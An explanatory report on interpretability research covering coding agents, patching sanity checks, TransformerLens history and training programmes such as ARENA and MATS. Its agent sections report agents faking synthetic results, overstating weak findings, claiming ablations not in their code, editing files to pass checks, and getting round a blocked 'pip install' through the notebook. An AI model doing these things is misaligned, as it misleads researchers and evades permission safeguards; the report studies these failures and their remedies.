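*You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes several months of using coding agents for interpretability experiments. Its main lesson is to give the agent a live notebook, which saves an agent as much reloading as it saves a person. Agents that write scripts also leave behind near-copies with names like `run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py`. Goodfire's agent, Scribe, sends cells to a Jupyter kernel and gets back text, error messages and plots. Goodfire has published the notebook tool, which works with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

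In an early test, Goodfire gave Scribe the genomics model Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder for it and the genome of *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. Scribe found one that responds to ribosomal RNA, a feature Goodfire and its partners had already reported in the Evo 2 preprint. In another test, Scribe looked for the neurons that let GPT-2 recite the digits of pi. Goodfire chose these examples itself and gives no success rate. It also published a set of interpretability tasks, but warns that it hasn't audited them rigorously.

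Most of the failures it describes made results look better than they were. When a bug blocked the real data, an agent might generate synthetic data and plot the expected trend. Agents described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", or built a write-up around the one input in a hundred that worked. They also accepted 100 percent accuracy when it came from an error in their own code.

Goodfire's remedy is to have a second model review the agent's work, either afterwards or while the agent is running. In one case, GPT-5 found a mistake in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4, though both models are now old.

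Agents whose permissions blocked `pip install` in the shell ran `!pip install` in the notebook instead, so a live kernel needs a sandbox. Hooks left over from earlier cells are as dangerous in an agent's notebook as in the Othello example, so the notebook needs the same restart and full rerun.

### Explaining a circuit or guessing it

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent using Claude Opus 4.1 could reproduce six published circuit analyses, including the name task in GPT-2 small. The agent received the list of components and had to explain each one, using the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns. It made about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones, but no better than those the same model gave when it received a fixed set of results in a single prompt.

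When the team asked Claude directly about the name circuit, it listed the heads by layer and number, along with their roles, but it never mentioned during the experiments that it recognised the task. To test how much Claude relied on the evidence, the team mixed shuffled values into the tool results. Accuracy fell sharply only when more than 70 percent of the values were shuffled. The experiments therefore mattered, but an agent's rediscovery of the name movers is very weak evidence that it can discover circuits, because it may already know the answer.

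The agent's disagreements with papers sometimes had merit. Its experiments did not consistently support the label "previous-token head" for one head in Pythia-160M. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token only 42 percent of the time.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided memorised answers by using 84 small transformers trained to implement known programs, such as counting or sorting. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal with an intervention. It can revise a refuted proposal, up to a limit of three rounds. The team tried it with four newer models:

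| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct type of component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code calls that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks. The benchmark has 43 attention components and 120 MLPs. It also has 43 components labeled "aggregator" or "router", the two roles that involve moving information, so these are probably the attention components. If so, labeling every attention component an "aggregator" and every MLP a "mapper" would score 64 percent without any experiment.

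The last two rows show that writing code that runs and planning a good test are separate skills. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half of its code calls failed. Sonnet's code nearly always ran, but its plans more often tested only part of the claim. The coding errors, also described in earlier sections, were wrong tensor shapes, misused TransformerLens functions and positions shifted by the start-of-text token.

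The final answers are also weak evidence of whether the agent tested anything. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with plain Claude Code on 31 of the circuits, using Sonnet 4.6 for both. Each described 76.7 percent of the tasks correctly, but Claude Code ran an intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

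A guess of this kind is less likely to work on a model trained on ordinary text. On a ten-component addition circuit in Llama-3-8B, HyVE explained eight components correctly with Sonnet and six with GPT-5.4. With Gemini, which had described the most tasks correctly on the small models, HyVE got one right and seven wrong, often because it treated a logit-lens signal as proof of a causal role. Ten components are a small sample, but direct logit attribution can lead people to make the same mistake.

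### Replicating papers and answering open questions

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 whole projects. In ten, an agent built on Scribe replicated interpretability papers. In another ten, the same agent answered open questions, and the last ten were human-written repositories. A second system, built on Claude Code, read each report, ran the code and repeated the experiments.

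Over 90 percent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 percent failed at least one check of whether the claims, plan and code agreed. These rates include the human projects, including one whose probe-training code had been lost. The grading was strict, because a project passed a check only if all three automated reviews passed it.

In a replication of the name task, the agent wrote that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2 percent of the original logit difference, which means it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit. In a replication about acronyms, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 but didn't mention that its code used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. In an open-ended project, removing the supposed circuit did only 73 percent as much damage as removing random components.

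None of these errors stopped the code from running. The first and third are visible in the printed numbers, but the second can be found only by noticing the slice `examples[:20]` in the code or repeating the calculation.

### Choosing a feature

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) tests the newest models with published results on this kind of work. Each agent gets a concept, such as Portuguese text, and has to find the best match among 131,072 sparse autoencoder features of Gemma-2-9B-IT. It writes test texts, sees which features respond and submits one feature. On 20 tasks, the benchmark compares that choice with a feature experts picked.

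| Measure | Best agent | Expert feature |
|---|---|---|
| How high the feature ranks on texts with the concept | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) | 100 |
| How well it separates them from other texts | 92.91 (Kimi K3) | 98.92 |
| How strongly it steers the model's output | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) | 57.75 |
| Average of the three | 65.82 (Kimi K3) | 85.56 |

To measure steering, GPT-4o rates how clearly an output expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. The steering score is the gain over the higher-rated of two baselines, an unsteered run and a run steered with a random vector of equal length, as a percentage of 4. The best agent's features therefore added about 1.3 points, compared with 2.3 for the experts' features.

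That gap probably overstates the agents' weakness. While searching, they could measure activations but had no tool for steering, so they couldn't test how well a feature steered before submitting it, and steering was where they differed most from the experts. Some of the expert features also came from public steering presets, which someone presumably chose because they steer well. The result mainly confirms that a feature can detect a concept without controlling it.

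Tan and colleagues also report that agents designed good contrasts but often misread the measurements or confused a document's format with its subject. Newer models scored only slightly higher. Claude Opus 5 averaged 65.41 and Opus 4.8 averaged 62.57, a difference smaller than the variation between Opus 4.8's runs.

Better tools don't always raise scores. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports that 38 percent of 50 automatic explanations of Gemma 2 features failed a check, for instance because they were too broad. An agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model only matched the scores of the simpler method, and human experts scored lower than both, which casts some doubt on the scoring. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes competing explanations and tests them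 on control prompts, which at least guards against settling on the first one.

### A plausible plot from the wrong hook point

Mistakes in interpretability code are easy to miss because most activations in a model have compatible shapes. Every point in GPT-2's residual stream holds a tensor of shape texts × tokens × 768, so a patch at the wrong point runs without an error. It also changes the model's behavior, and the effect usually varies by layer and position, as a real result would.

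Suppose an agent repeats the residual-stream sweep from the name task and writes this function, using the variables from that notebook:

```python
def patched(source, layer, positions):
    stored = source[f"blocks.{layer}.hook_out"]
    def patch(resid, hook):
        resid[:, positions] = stored[:, positions]
        return resid
    return model.run_with_hooks(
        corrupted_tokens, fwd_hooks=[(f"blocks.{layer}.hook_in", patch)])
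```

The function takes the activation after a layer and inserts it before the same layer, so the model applies that layer twice. The first line should read `hook_in`. Each row of the heatmap would show roughly what the next row should show. The effect would probably still move from the repeated name to the final "to", but one layer early, so a researcher who remembers the published circuit might well accept the plot.

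Three comparisons with known answers expose the mistake:

```python
def gap(a, b):
    return (a - b).abs().max().item()

corrupted_logits, corrupted_cache = model.run_with_cache(corrupted_tokens)
everywhere = slice(None)
second_name = 10

for layer in range(12):
    itself = gap(patched(corrupted_cache, layer, everywhere), corrupted_logits)
    full = gap(patched(cache, layer, everywhere), logits)
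    print(layer, itself, full)

print(gap(patched(cache, 0, [second_name]), logits))
```

All the printed values should be zero apart from rounding. `itself` patches the corrupted run into itself, which can't change the output. `full` copies the clean residual stream into every position of one layer. All later computation depends only on that stream, so the logits must match those of the clean run. The last line patches only the token that differs between the prompts, before the first layer, which turns the corrupted input into the clean one. The faulty function gives clearly non-zero values on all of these checks.

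The code compares full logits because changes in different prompts could cancel in an average logit difference. Other mistakes pass some of the checks:

| Mistake | Run into itself | Every position | Changed token, layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads after the layer, writes before it | fails | fails | fails |
| Hook leaves the activation unchanged | passes | fails | fails |
| `second_name` is off by one | passes | passes | fails |
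| Metric reads the wrong token | passes | passes | passes |

Self-patching is never enough alone, because a hook that does nothing also passes that check. The off-by-one error arises if the agent counts tokens without the start token. It then places the repeated name at position 9, where TransformerLens has the comma. Every patch there has exactly zero effect, so the agent could report that the repeated name doesn't matter.

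Patching can't reveal an error in the metric. If the agent swaps the right and wrong names, the numerator and denominator of the normalised score both change sign, so the heatmap stays the same. The raw clean value would be −3.55 instead of 3.55, so it's worth printing that number and the tokens before plotting anything.

The same idea works for other experiments. In a sweep over heads, patching all 144 at once must restore the clean answer, because only heads move information between positions and both prompts end with the same token. A probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance on new data. For steering, a random vector of the same length is a useful control, as in SAEScientist-Bench.

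### Nanda's advice a year later

In September 2025, Nanda advised newcomers to make language models a core part of their research coding. When learning a new library, though, he said they should first write the code by hand, using a chat model only as a tutor and not pasting in its answers. For later work he recommended Cursor, a code editor with a built-in model, because it made the generated code easy to read. He thought Claude Code was bad for learning and best kept for first drafts and throwaway work. He also advised researchers to re-implement by hand any key experiment that a model had mostly written before writing up the project.

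The later studies don't test learners, so they support the first part only indirectly. The errors Khan and colleagues list are the ones people make when writing their first patching script, and the checks above require knowing that a position or layer is wrong. Someone who has never made those mistakes will have trouble asking an agent to look for them.

The advice about tools is out of date. Tan and colleagues ran eight of their ten agents in Cursor, which now works as an agent, and Scribe lets Claude Code work cell by cell. Sonnet 4.6's 93 percent success rate in running code suggests that buggy drafts are now less of a problem, though the plans behind them still need attention.

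Re-implementation has worked best, and an agent can do it. Bai and colleagues' system found the 20-example shortcut because it worked independently, repeating the experiment from the instructions without seeing the original report. Agents still need some supervision. In early runs, Bai and colleagues' agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, and it occasionally altered code it had been told to copy exactly. A different model, or a person, is also less likely than the same model to repeat the original mistake.

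### Whether researchers still need to read the code

Goodfire expects many of the failures it saw to disappear as models improve, and Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.8 between their scores and a general index of model ability. A commenter on *Human guided agentic research*, a proposed research agenda, complains that much of the agenda is about the failings of current models and that tools built around them quickly go out of date.

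Human review is also slow and incomplete. Bai and colleagues' experts needed 2.2 hours per project. The automated reviewer caught 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, plus 51 they had missed. Outside interpretability, a researcher reports in Fred Hutch's *Bipartite* (2026) that an agent also found bugs in human-written programs, including his own, by checking papers against their code.

Goodfire adds that unreviewed experiments do less harm than unreviewed software, because researchers can work on related questions in the meantime. That is true only if nothing builds on the unreviewed result. Goodfire often starts several follow-up experiments right after a first success, and if a bug caused that success, all of the follow-ups are based on an error.

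Reading every line probably matters less than it did in 2025, since a second agent can do much of it. But the experts in Bai and colleagues' study found 20 problems that the automated reviewer missed, and a report can mislead its reviewer. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents claiming to have run ablation studies that aren't in their code. When an experiment supports a claim, the lines most worth reading are those that select the data, name the hook points, set the token positions and compute the metric. These make up about ten lines of a typical patching script, and the patching checks can't test the metric or the choice of data.

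## From Anthropic's Garcon to public libraries and courses: who can do the work

Someone checking an agent's patching code needs to know what a hook point is, and in 2021 that was hard to learn outside an AI company. Independent researchers mostly wrote their own hooks. Anthropic had an in-house system, Garcon, and many of the ideas in TransformerLens later came from it.

### How Garcon worked

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Garcon*, explain that PyTorch hooks in a notebook work well for a small model, but that there is no obvious way to use this setup with a model that needs several machines. Garcon keeps the model on a server, and the notebook sends requests to that server. To start a server, a researcher supplies a name and the path of a saved model. Garcon detects the rest, including how many GPUs to use. A server started from a notebook shuts down after an hour without use.

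Each model has named probe points, such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`. The user attaches a function that receives the tensor at that point and an object for storing results. If the function returns a tensor, the model uses it in place of the original, as with a PyTorch hook. Garcon sends the function itself to the server, so the function can contain any Python code and keep a running result over many inputs.

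That matters when a researcher wants to know what makes each neuron most active, which can take millions of texts. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP, so storing one layer's activations for a million texts of 1,000 tokens would take 12.3 TB. The ten highest values for each neuron take 123 KB. In Garcon's style, a function that keeps only those could look like this:

```python
def keep_top(save_ctx, acts):                  # texts x tokens x neurons
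    new = acts.flatten(0, 1)
    old = getattr(save_ctx, "top", new[:0])
    save_ctx.top = torch.cat([old, new]).topk(10, dim=0).values
```

A real version would also store which texts the values came from.

Several colleagues can share a server, because Garcon stores results separately for each connection. (The nnsight paper's description, in which every user needs a separate copy of the model, doesn't match this.)

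Garcon was only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied on Anthropic's existing software for running models across many GPUs. By December 2021 the company used it for essentially all its interpretability work, even on models small enough to run in a notebook. Using a server that already had the model in memory shortened what Elhage and colleagues call the "time to first plot". They published the design and invited other laboratories to get in touch, but said the implementation was closely tied to Anthropic's model code.

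### What Nanda built after leaving

Nanda, who had helped write that description, left Anthropic and tried independent research. In a note on PyPI, he writes that he became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He says there was excellent software for using and training models, but very little for studying how they work internally. He wrote a library called EasyTransformer, later renamed TransformerLens, and credits Garcon's interface for its core features. In *Transformer Lens*, an early version of the documentation, he says he mainly wanted to make the gap between having an idea and seeing the result as short as possible, so that research would "feel like play".

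Before that, a newcomer had to do all the hook work of the first section by hand, and repeat much of it for the next model family. The library's older instructions, which Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLens* reproduces, need three lines:

```python
import transformer_lens
model = transformer_lens.HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")
logits, activations = model.run_with_cache("Hello World")
```

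Version 3 uses the loading call from the first notebook above. The newcomer still has to learn what to look for in `activations`, and the same instructions refer them to an ARENA exercise for that.

TransformerLens gave people outside Anthropic an interface like Garcon's, but not access to Anthropic's models. Garcon worked with any model Anthropic trained, while the first versions of TransformerLens handled GPT-2-style models. Nanda argued in the PyPI note that many important problems need only a small model and a notebook on Google Colab, a service that provides GPUs through the browser.

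### ARENA

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week course in London with an optional first week. Its exercises are online, so people can do them without attending. Participants first build a transformer like GPT-2 from scratch. In Chapter 1.2, they learn to use TransformerLens, including caching and hooks, then read attention heads and run a first patching experiment. Chapter 1.4.1 covers activation patching in more depth. The interpretability week also includes the name task and linear probes. ARENA added attribution graphs for its eighth course, in summer 2026.

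The table compares that course with the seventh, held in January and February 2026, using ARENA's reported figures. Participants rated their own confidence out of 10.

| | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants at the end | 29 | 26 |
| Had or were pursuing a doctorate | 7 | 12 |
| Over a year as a software engineer | 7 | 4 |
| Confidence in identifying circuits | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
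| Estimated time to learn the interpretability week alone | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

ARENA's sixth course had about 280 applicants and 27 participants. By the eighth, applications had more than doubled, but the number of places had hardly changed. ARENA gives the number of offers for the eighth course once as 30 and once as 35. The higher figure fits the other numbers, since eight people couldn't come and 27 started. With 35 offers, about 6 percent of applicants got one.

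ARENA's course brought in people from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, many of whom had little experience with the tools. They rated their PyTorch skills at 4.3 on average before starting. But applicants have to pass a coding test, eight of the 26 participants already worked in AI safety or held a fellowship, and ARENA says the course isn't truly entry-level.

Confidence is a weak measure of skill. Average confidence in identifying circuits rose by 3.6 points, even though several participants found the pace of the interpretability week intense and some said they and others had got through only about half the material. The fall in the self-study estimate may mean that AI tutors have made it easier to learn alone, or that this group judged differently. One participant thought the course's main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than faster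 learning.

ARENA counts six participants with confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety among the results of its eighth course, but all six had their offers before the course began. Two others were in hiring processes that came directly from attending. Those two cases are better evidence of the course's effect, though neither person had been hired when it ended.

### MATS

ARENA teaches techniques, while MATS (originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) gives people a mentor and several months to do research. MATS's *Winter 2024* reports a cohort of 63 fellows and 20 mentors. Its *Summer 2026* announces 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so the number of fellows per mentor fell from about three to just over one.

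MATS reports that 52 percent of its fellows' presentations in winter 2023–24 involved interpretability. Nanda runs one of the programme's best-known streams and selects people by watching them do research. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced a five-week online phase for about 32 candidates, after which a smaller group would continue. Most candidates don't reach the second phase. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, Nanda says he helped eight to ten such candidates from an earlier round write papers based on their short projects.

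MATS says it welcomes technical researchers with no experience of machine learning. In its 2024 survey of people from the first four programmes, 40 percent had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification and 20 percent had a doctorate. Of the 72 who answered, 78 percent were working on alignment, either in an organisation or independently, and 68 percent had published alignment research, most often as posts on the forum LessWrong.

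### What self-selection does to these figures

Only 46 percent of the roughly 157 alumni answered that survey, and the 78 percent figure represents 56 people. If none of those who didn't answer worked on alignment, the true share would be 36 percent. If all of them did, it would be 90 percent. People who have left a field are probably less likely to fill in a survey about it, so the true share is more likely below 78 percent than above it. An unsigned analysis of a later MATS survey warns of this problem and treats its own results as an upper limit.

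Even a survey that everyone answered would not show what effect MATS had. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit of 17 such programmes including ARENA and MATS, found none that had published a comparison group. The audit highlights that 30% of alumni in MATS's own survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might well have entered the field anyway.

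Suppose that 78 of every 100 alumni end up in alignment work. If 70 of every 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place do too, about 8 of those alumni would not have done this work without the programme. If only 30 do, that number rises to about 48, though the programme would still publish the same 78 percent.

The audit proposes making this comparison with the programmes' existing application scores. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be nearly equal in ability, so a gap in their later careers would mostly reflect the programme. Single cohorts are too small for this, so several programmes would have to pool their data. The comparison also wouldn't show whether the employer would have found someone just as good.

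MATS replied that its main goal is to get strong people into safety careers as quickly as possible, not to recruit people who would never have entered the field otherwise. That goal is sensible, but a placement rate can't measure speed either. In the 2024 survey, 10 percent of alumni said that MATS brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said one to six months. These figures are a better measure of speed, but they are also the alumni's own guesses.

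### Tools that need no code

In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for drawing attribution graphs of open-weight models, this time publishing working code as well as a description. Two Anthropic research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the library, circuit-tracer. The website Neuronpedia lets users run it in the browser without writing code. They can enter a prompt, get a graph of the steps that led to the next token, and group or label the graph's parts.

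Circuit-tracer builds its graphs with transcoders, networks that approximate the model's MLPs using features like those of a sparse autoencoder. Each feature node represents a feature at one token position, and the weight of an edge is the amount one feature directly adds to another's input. If a feature has an activation of 3 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to a later feature's input, the edge has a weight of 1.5. This extends direct logit attribution from the final scores to intermediate steps.

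The calculation holds the attention patterns fixed, so a graph can't explain why a head attended to one token and not another. It also depends on how well the transcoders imitate the MLPs, and someone has to train them for each model first. A graph is therefore a hypothesis, which the user can test by changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as expected. Anthropic published some graphs that it hadn't analysed and invited others to look for circuits in them, so people can begin this research in a browser.

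### What the adoption figures count

The download tracker depscope listed 19,350 weekly downloads of *transformer-lens* in May 2026. Each installation counts as a download, so one person can account for many. Colab gives each new session a clean machine, so someone who installs the library in a new session every weekday adds five downloads a week. If everyone worked like that, the figure would represent fewer than 4,000 users. Automated tests also reinstall the library each time they run, which would lower the number of users further.

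GitHub stars, which people click to bookmark a project, measure attention. TransformerLens had about 2,000 in August 2025 and nnsight had 626, according to SourcePulse's *Neel Nanda*. TransformerLens is the older library and people seldom remove stars, so the gap doesn't show which library researchers were choosing that year.

Code that depends on a library is better evidence of use, because someone had to write it. A commenter on Manifund counted more than 500 public repositories that rely on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and METR. The count includes coursework and abandoned projects, and it leaves out private code, where companies do much of their work.

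The share of interpretability papers that use each library would be a better measure of its use in research. Calculating it would require checking the papers' code as well as their text, since a paper can use TransformerLens for one model and raw hooks for another, as several in the first section did. None of these measures would show how many people could do the research only because the library existed.

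### What still keeps people out

Current tools let a student with a browser repeat the name task in an afternoon, whereas in 2021 the student would first have spent days writing hooks. The remaining barriers have less to do with software.

Computing power is one limit on who can do the work. GPT-2 small runs on a laptop, but the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model alone take up 16 GB. MATS gives fellows in its autumn 2026 programme $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. An independent researcher on a tight budget can't match that, and NDIF's free service requires a link to the United States. Outsiders can't study the internals of closed models on any budget. An Anthropic employee could use Garcon on the company's largest models in 2021, but outsiders still have no equivalent access to Claude.

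Many people also can't spend months away from work or family. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time course for them.

Good mentors are harder to add than course places. In the 2024 survey, 72 percent of MATS alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82 percent said the same of their peers. About 2,200 people applied for around 120 offers in the summer 2026 programme, according to the unsigned analysis. Alumni in the later survey credited MATS with better skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional contacts (24) and a mentor's reference (21). A free library and online exercises can provide the skills but not the other three. The audit cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, in a field that is short of senior mentors. If that is right,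 easier tools may mainly increase the number of people waiting for supervision.

Nanda says that industry labs require stronger engineering skills than interpretability research on small models does. Garcon suggests why, since Anthropic had to synchronize processes across many GPUs before anyone could plot anything. A few tidy notebooks don't show that someone can do this. One MATS fellow thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job.

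Judgement about what to study is the hardest barrier to measure. MATS tries to test for something like it. According to the unsigned analysis, research skills made up 50 percent of an applicant's score on its empirical research track, and technical execution made up 35 percent. Coding agents will probably make judgement matter even more relative to coding skill, because they can already write most of the code but often plan poor tests.

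### Small models and convenient methods

The libraries may also influence what people study. For years TransformerLens was easiest to use with small models, and ARENA's first exercises used them too. The survey in the nnsight section found that most papers studied only weak models, though it didn't record why.

How much this matters depends on whether findings from small models hold in larger ones. In an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda cited induction heads as the best evidence that they do. Researchers found them in a two-layer model and then in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that algorithms and the types of components that implement them also tend to recur across model sizes, although larger models have larger circuits.

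Such comparisons can only use tasks that the small model can do, so they can't show whether the same holds for behaviour that appears only in large models, such as recognising that they are being evaluated. In the interview, Nanda accepted a related criticism, that researchers had picked neat, algorithmic tasks. He thought all the evidence was consistent with the methods working up to some level of difficulty and failing completely beyond it. He counted three well-understood circuits in real language models at the time and wanted at least 20.

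A convenient method can still be a good one, though convenience is a poor reason to choose it. A linear probe needs only one stored vector per text, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective. In Othello-GPT, the simpler probe also gave the better description once it had the right labels. The greater risk is that researchers will study questions less if they have no ready-made function for them. Questions about attention patterns are an example, because attribution graphs hold the patterns fixed and vLLM-Lens doesn't collect them.

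### A few maintainers

Much of this access depends on very few people. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, wrote on Manifund that TransformerLens had been invaluable in creating the course. Bryce Meyer, then the library's maintainer, applied there in 2025 for $10,000 to pay himself for two months and $3,000 for Fabian, whom he was mentoring. The full goal of $30,000 would have paid for Meyer's work on the library for the rest of the year. Nanda suggested that Meyer apply and paid for the first two months himself. He disclosed that he had created the library and that some of his projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that he had funding to work full-time until the end of 2025.

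The library's lead maintainer has changed several times. MATS lists Joseph Bloom, a fellow whom Nanda mentored, as a former maintainer. He now leads a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. The lead maintainer changed again after Meyer, in February 2026, two months before Larson released version 3.0. Each change risks losing knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why a loader treats one model family differently.

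The sums are small compared with what the field spends on training people. By the audit's estimate, AI safety talent programmes have received at least $70 million. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow $27,000 ($15,000 as a stipend and $12,000 for computing), nearly as much as the goal of the TransformerLens request.

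## Working habits taught to new interpretability researchers

A newcomer who can load a model and patch a head still has to decide what to run next, usually with little supervision. Neel Nanda has written two guides for such newcomers, one in 2022 and a much longer one in September 2025. In the later one, he advises spending at most a month, about 200 working hours, on the basics and then learning by doing research. He recommends starting with two to four weeks of throwaway projects that last one to five days each, then working in sprints of one or two weeks and dropping a project at the end of a sprint unless it is going very well.

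### Fast skills first

Nanda sorts research skills by how long a person has to wait for feedback.

| Wait for feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | planning, writing, running and debugging an experiment; interpreting its result |
| Days | understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | choosing the next experiment; deciding when to give up on a direction; recognising a bad idea without trying it |
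| Months | coming up with good ideas |

He teaches them in this order because people learn by doing something and seeing how it turned out. Someone who runs ten experiments a day gets about 200 results in a month, but makes only two to four decisions about whether to continue a sprint and may not find out whether even one research idea was any good.

Beginners can put off learning the skills that take longest to develop by relying on someone else's judgement. Nanda suggests taking an idea from a mentor or extending a published paper, for example by checking whether a single direction controls refusal in a model that nobody has tested. That project can reuse the original data, but applying the method to a concept other than refusal is harder because it needs a new dataset.

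He also has exercises that give feedback within hours on a kind of judgement that would otherwise take weeks or months to test. Before a meeting, trainees write down what they expect their mentor to say, then compare it with what the mentor says. They can also read a paper's introduction, stop, and predict the methods and results.

Nanda rates spotting subtle bugs as slower to learn than the other skills in the fast group, although it is part of everyday experimental work. Unlike a crash, which shows up within seconds, a patch at the wrong token position goes unnoticed until someone checks, so a beginner could run 200 experiments without getting better at noticing that mistake.

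The 2022 guide already favoured short feedback loops. It told readers to spend at least a third of their time writing code, and compared good research to a weekend hackathon. It described three ways to continue after the basics (building on a paper, attempting an open problem, or reading around the field) and suggested trying another after several unproductive weeks, whereas the 2025 guide measures time spent stuck in hours. Nanda also changed his mind about what to study. In 2022 he recommended the name-task notebook as a base for new projects. By 2025 he still thought its techniques were worth learning, but said that finding another circuit was no longer enough for a new contribution.

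### Rules for exploring

Nanda divides a project into four phases: finding an idea, exploring, testing a hypothesis and writing up. Exploring often takes more than half the time, and it makes beginners uneasy because they think they should have a plan. He says they don't need one as long as they are learning. He measures progress in this phase by information gained per hour, and most of his rules follow from that.

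When runs are short, he recommends making a new plot every few minutes. Early in a project, the right explanation is probably one the researcher hasn't thought of yet. Many quick, varied observations are more likely to suggest it than a thorough test of the first guess.

Nanda advises researchers to change approach after two hours without learning anything, and says it's fine to change problem after two or three dead ends. For larger projects, the limits are five hours for an approach and two days for the whole direction. He sets these limits because people get absorbed in one odd result and don't notice that they have stopped learning. He also warns against switching so often that one never learns how to get unstuck.

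He suggests that researchers who have run out of ideas gather raw material by reading the model's outputs and examples from the dataset, changing the prompt, training a probe, or trying the logit lens or steering. He also suggests setting a five-minute timer and writing down every possible explanation.

Before any run of more than 30 minutes, the researcher should ask whether something quicker would give the same information. This takes only a few minutes, and a smaller sample is often enough.

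Nanda recommends keeping a research log and a separate document for the best findings. He suggests that researchers practise choosing experiments by writing down why each one seemed worth running, then checking later whether they were right. The log also records failed attempts, which people forget when they write up the one that worked.

Before testing a hypothesis, a researcher should spend five minutes listing ways it could be false, because feeling convinced of it doesn't make it true. *Alignment drift*, for example, is a plan to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on generic data and measure whether it becomes misaligned. The plan lists reasons a positive result might be misleading. One is that training may simply damage the model, so the plan includes a test of the model's general abilities.

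Nanda's last rule is that researchers should decide, each time they write code, whether to write something quick that works or something careful that will save debugging later. The right choice depends on how much other work will rely on the code.

### A stuck researcher, hour by hour

One of Nanda's exercises is to make a happiness steering vector for a model such as GPT-2 small. The researcher collects activations from the middle of the model on 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, subtracts the sad average from the happy one, and adds the difference to the residual stream while the model generates text. A second language model rates how happy the generated texts are. The day described below is invented, but his guide warns about both technical mistakes in it.

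At 9:00 the researcher averages the activations over all tokens, scales the difference to a fixed length and adds it at layer 6. The ratings don't rise. By 10:00 they are rewriting the prompts and trying layers 5 and 7, and by 11:00 the log has six entries, all ending in "no change".

Two hours have passed without progress, so the researcher stops rewriting prompts and spends five minutes listing possible explanations. The hook may not be running, or the steering strength may be wrong. The two sets of prompts may differ in something besides mood, or a few unusual tokens may dominate the averages.

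A single forward pass can check the last of these. The researcher plots the length of the residual vector at each position and finds about 3,000 at the first token and less than 100 everywhere else. The first token is the start-of-text marker. It has the same vector in every prompt, because no earlier token can influence it, so it would cancel in the subtraction if all the prompts were equally long. But suppose the happy prompts have 10 tokens and the sad ones 12. The marker then contributes

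3,000 / 10 − 3,000 / 12 = 300 − 250 = 50

to the length of the difference. If the real difference in mood has a length of 5, the "happiness" vector mostly records how long the prompts were.

At 11:30 the researcher leaves out the first token and tries six steering strengths on ten short prompts. The ratings rise at two strengths, and the text becomes incoherent at the highest.

By noon the researcher has an exciting result, so they switch from exploring to testing and spend another five minutes listing reasons the result might be wrong. Any vector of that length might raise the ratings. The happy prompts might mostly be about holidays, so the model may be writing about holidays rather than sounding happy. The researcher also chose the steering strength after seeing the ratings. To check these concerns, they run a random vector of the same length, then fix the strength, try new prompts on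 other subjects, and read 20 outputs chosen at random. They also compare steering with starting each prompt with a cheerful sentence, since Nanda thinks a steering method should beat a change of prompt before anyone recommends it.

At 14:00 the researcher wants to repeat the test at all 12 layers on 500 prompts, which would take 90 minutes. They first try three layers and 20 prompts, which takes about one minute. The short run shows that the strength they chose is far too high in the early layers, where the residual vectors are shorter, so the long run would have produced nonsense in those layers.

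At 15:00, before starting the corrected long run, the researcher leaves the plotting code rough but moves the averaging and steering code into functions and tests them, because a mistake there would affect every result.

If the list at 11:00 had led to two more dead ends, Nanda's advice would have been to feel free to pick another problem.

### Why the risky step comes first

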